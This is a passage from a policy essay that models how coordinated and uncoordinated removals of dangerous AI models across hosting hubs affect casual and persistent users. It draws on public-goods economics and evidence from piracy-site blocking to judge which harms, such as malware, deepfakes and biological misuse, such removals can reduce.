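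Reading a post doesn't always reveal what is wrong with it, either. Roth and Lai point out that a prominent Russian account posing as an African-American woman on Twitter in 2016 posted mostly true things, so moderators had to find out who was behind it. Models therefore differ from posts in degree, but the difference has a large effect on costs, because a hub has to spend computing time on a file before it knows whether there is anything to object to.

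### Ten hubs and one model

Suppose that ten hubs, each with a tenth of all users, carry the same dangerous model. Each removes it with probability 0.9, and no hub influences another. On average one hub in ten keeps the model, so its expected availability, weighted by use, falls by 90%. But it disappears only if all ten remove it, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%:

chance that at least one hub still has it = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

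These figures describe different people. Somebody who looks only on their usual hub has a 10% chance of finding the model, while somebody who checks all ten has a 65% chance. For everyone in between,

chance of getting the model = a + m × (s − a)

where a is the chance that the person's usual hub still has it, s is the chance that any hub does, and m is the chance that someone who has to look elsewhere finds a surviving copy. The table shows how the answer changes with the user's persistence and the hubs' behaviour.

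| How the hubs behave | User never looks elsewhere (m = 0) | User finds a surviving copy half the time (m = 0.5) | User always finds one (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten decide independently | 10% | 38% | 65% |
| All ten follow one decision, which is to remove with probability 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine decide independently and one never removes anything | 19% | 60% | 100% |

Adding hubs widens the gap. With 50 equally used hubs, the casual user's chance is still 10%, but the model remains on at least one hub 99.5% of the time. Even with only ten independent hubs, each would have to remove the model about 99% of the time to bring the persistent user's chance down to 10%.

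Real hubs, however, are not independent, and some of their connections help. Card companies can pressure several hubs at once, and a shared blocklist would move hubs towards the second row, where a user gains nothing by persisting. But a mistake on that list could remove a harmless model from all ten hubs.

Other connections make survival more likely. Civitai's bans prompted volunteers to make new copies. Wang and colleagues found 2,093 entries whose makers had included links to the same model on other hubs, which makes a surviving copy easier to find. The single holdout in the third row is an archive that exists to keep deleted models. How well the other nine hubs coordinate then makes no difference to a persistent user.

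The assumption of equal use is unrealistic too, and dropping it strengthens the case for action by large hubs. Civitai alone had about 45% of the entries that Wang and colleagues collected, more than twice mastodon.social's share of Mastodon users. Entries measure use poorly, but download counts may be worse. CivArchive's entries average 23,023 downloads and Civitai's average 1,549, presumably because CivArchive carries over totals from elsewhere.

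If one hub instead has 64% of users and nine others have 4% each, and only the large hub removes a model, a casual user's chance of finding it falls from 100% to 36%. No fediverse server could cause so large a drop alone. A persistent user still finds the model every time.

### Total effort and the weakest link

Economists have a name for something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it: a public good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people's willingness to provide one depends on how their separate contributions combine. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n people and X is what everybody gets, the main possibilities are

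total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁ to xₙ

best shot: X = the largest of x₁ to xₙ

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways that safety can depend on people's efforts. The city's safety might depend on all the work that goes into one wall, on the lowest point of that wall, or on the highest of several walls.

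Keeping a model away from casual users depends on total effort, because each hub that removes it reduces access by that hub's share of users. Keeping it away from a persistent user depends on the weakest link, because that user needs only one hub that still hosts it. Detecting malware depends on the best shot, because every hub can use the hash published by a single researcher who finds it.

Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less severely when the weakest link decides the outcome, because nobody can rely on someone else to make up for their own neglect. The problem is more severe when the best shot decides the outcome, because everyone can wait for another person to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the predicted pattern when they tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The failure to fund IFTAS's shared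 scanner fits this pattern too.

The encouraging result about weakest links helps little with an archive of deleted models because it assumes that each participant wants the public good at least somewhat. In Varian's version, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is, and the archive's operators see no benefit in removing models. Varian also shows that adding participants tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone very capable and someone careless.

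Varian's analysis of liability gives lawmakers a reason to treat the two problems differently. In the total-effort case, whoever can prevent failure most cheaply should bear the penalty. For casual misuse of models, that is probably a large hub, which can search its own files. In the weakest-link case, Varian favours a negligence rule, in which everyone must meet a standard of care and pays only for falling below it. A minimum standard for all hubs would follow the same logic, but it would not reach operators whom courts cannot find.

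### Which harms partial coordination reduces

If 1,000 casual users would each harm one person with a model, and removals from hubs stop nine-tenths of them from getting it, about 900 people are spared. But if a single capable group would use the model to cause a disaster, and will check every hub, the same removals lower its chance of getting the model only from 100% to 65%. Even that assumes nobody in the group downloaded a copy earlier.

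| Harm | What the damage mostly depends on | What partial coordination can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malware hidden in model files | How many people download them | A great deal |
| Sexual images made with browser tools | How many casual users have access | A great deal, if the companies running the tools take part |
| Sexual images made on request | A few skilled producers and the models they keep | Less |
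| Child abuse images | Both the number of users and how much each produces | Something, mainly against casual users |
| Ordinary cybercrime | How many unskilled attackers get useful help | Something, especially for the strongest models |
| A biological attack | Whether one capable group succeeds | Little |

With malware, every removal protects somebody who would have downloaded the file, even if it survives on another site.

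It is less clear whether the comparison holds for sexual images. A company can stop a casual user who uploads photographs to its browser tool by filtering or closing the tool. On 4chan, though, many people who want such images don't use a model themselves. They ask one of the board's skilled producers, known as "wizards". The most prolific wizard made 780 of the items Cui and colleagues found in 41 days, or about 19 a day. Removing models from hubs may stop some requesters from becoming producers, but it won't stop a producer who has already saved what they need.

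Deleting every celebrity adapter from a hub does little to protect a classmate or a colleague. Among the sexual adapters that the researchers could tie to a particular person, 98.6% imitated female celebrities. But most people in the images were not celebrities, and many of their pictures can be made without an adapter for that person. Wan, a general open-weight video model that can animate a single photograph, produced about two-thirds of the videos. To protect people who are not celebrities, companies would have to control general tools such as Wan, and they can control only the ones they run themselves.

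A model with its refusals removed could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on what it can do. Most such models help with ordinary misuse, where fewer users should mean less damage. A model capable enough to guide a biological attack would belong in the last row, where the number of downloads would hardly matter.

### Whether friction slows skilled people

Partial removal might slow skilled people too, since even they dislike inconvenience. The best evidence on this kind of friction comes from online piracy. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines court orders that made Britain's main internet providers block piracy sites. After the providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other piracy sites or got round the block, and did not watch more on legal services. When the providers blocked 19 more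 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014, piracy fell, and affected users' visits to paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12%.

The pirated films stayed online throughout. Danaher and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it, which is greater when most of the familiar alternatives are blocked too. This is encouraging for partial coordination between hubs, since the effect did not require blocking every site.

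However, the evidence is mostly about ordinary viewers, who could switch to a legal service for a few pounds a month. Someone looking for a model that makes abuse images has no legal substitute and may search for longer.

Earlier piracy cases also suggest that hubs can achieve more by deleting the files they store than by persuading an index such as CivArchive to drop its links. Megaupload stored pirated files itself, and its closure increased sales of major films. Kino.to only linked to files on other sites, and new link sites replaced it. Hugging Face is in Megaupload's position for the files it stores, while CivArchive's index is more like Kino.to.

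Extra trouble deters a skilled attacker only if it is large compared with what they hope to gain. Varian models a contest in which an attacker's effort cancels out a defender's. The attacker gives up if their ratio of cost to benefit is high compared with the defender's. If it is comparatively low, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps going. A missing download page may discourage a bored teenager, but a competent programmer needs little more than the time to find another copy or remove the refusals at home.

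As in a staged release, delay can still help defenders if a few extra days let a company patch its browser. The same delay would barely hinder a group planning a biological attack over many months. Against such a group, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during training probably offers more protection than removing copies of the model afterwards.
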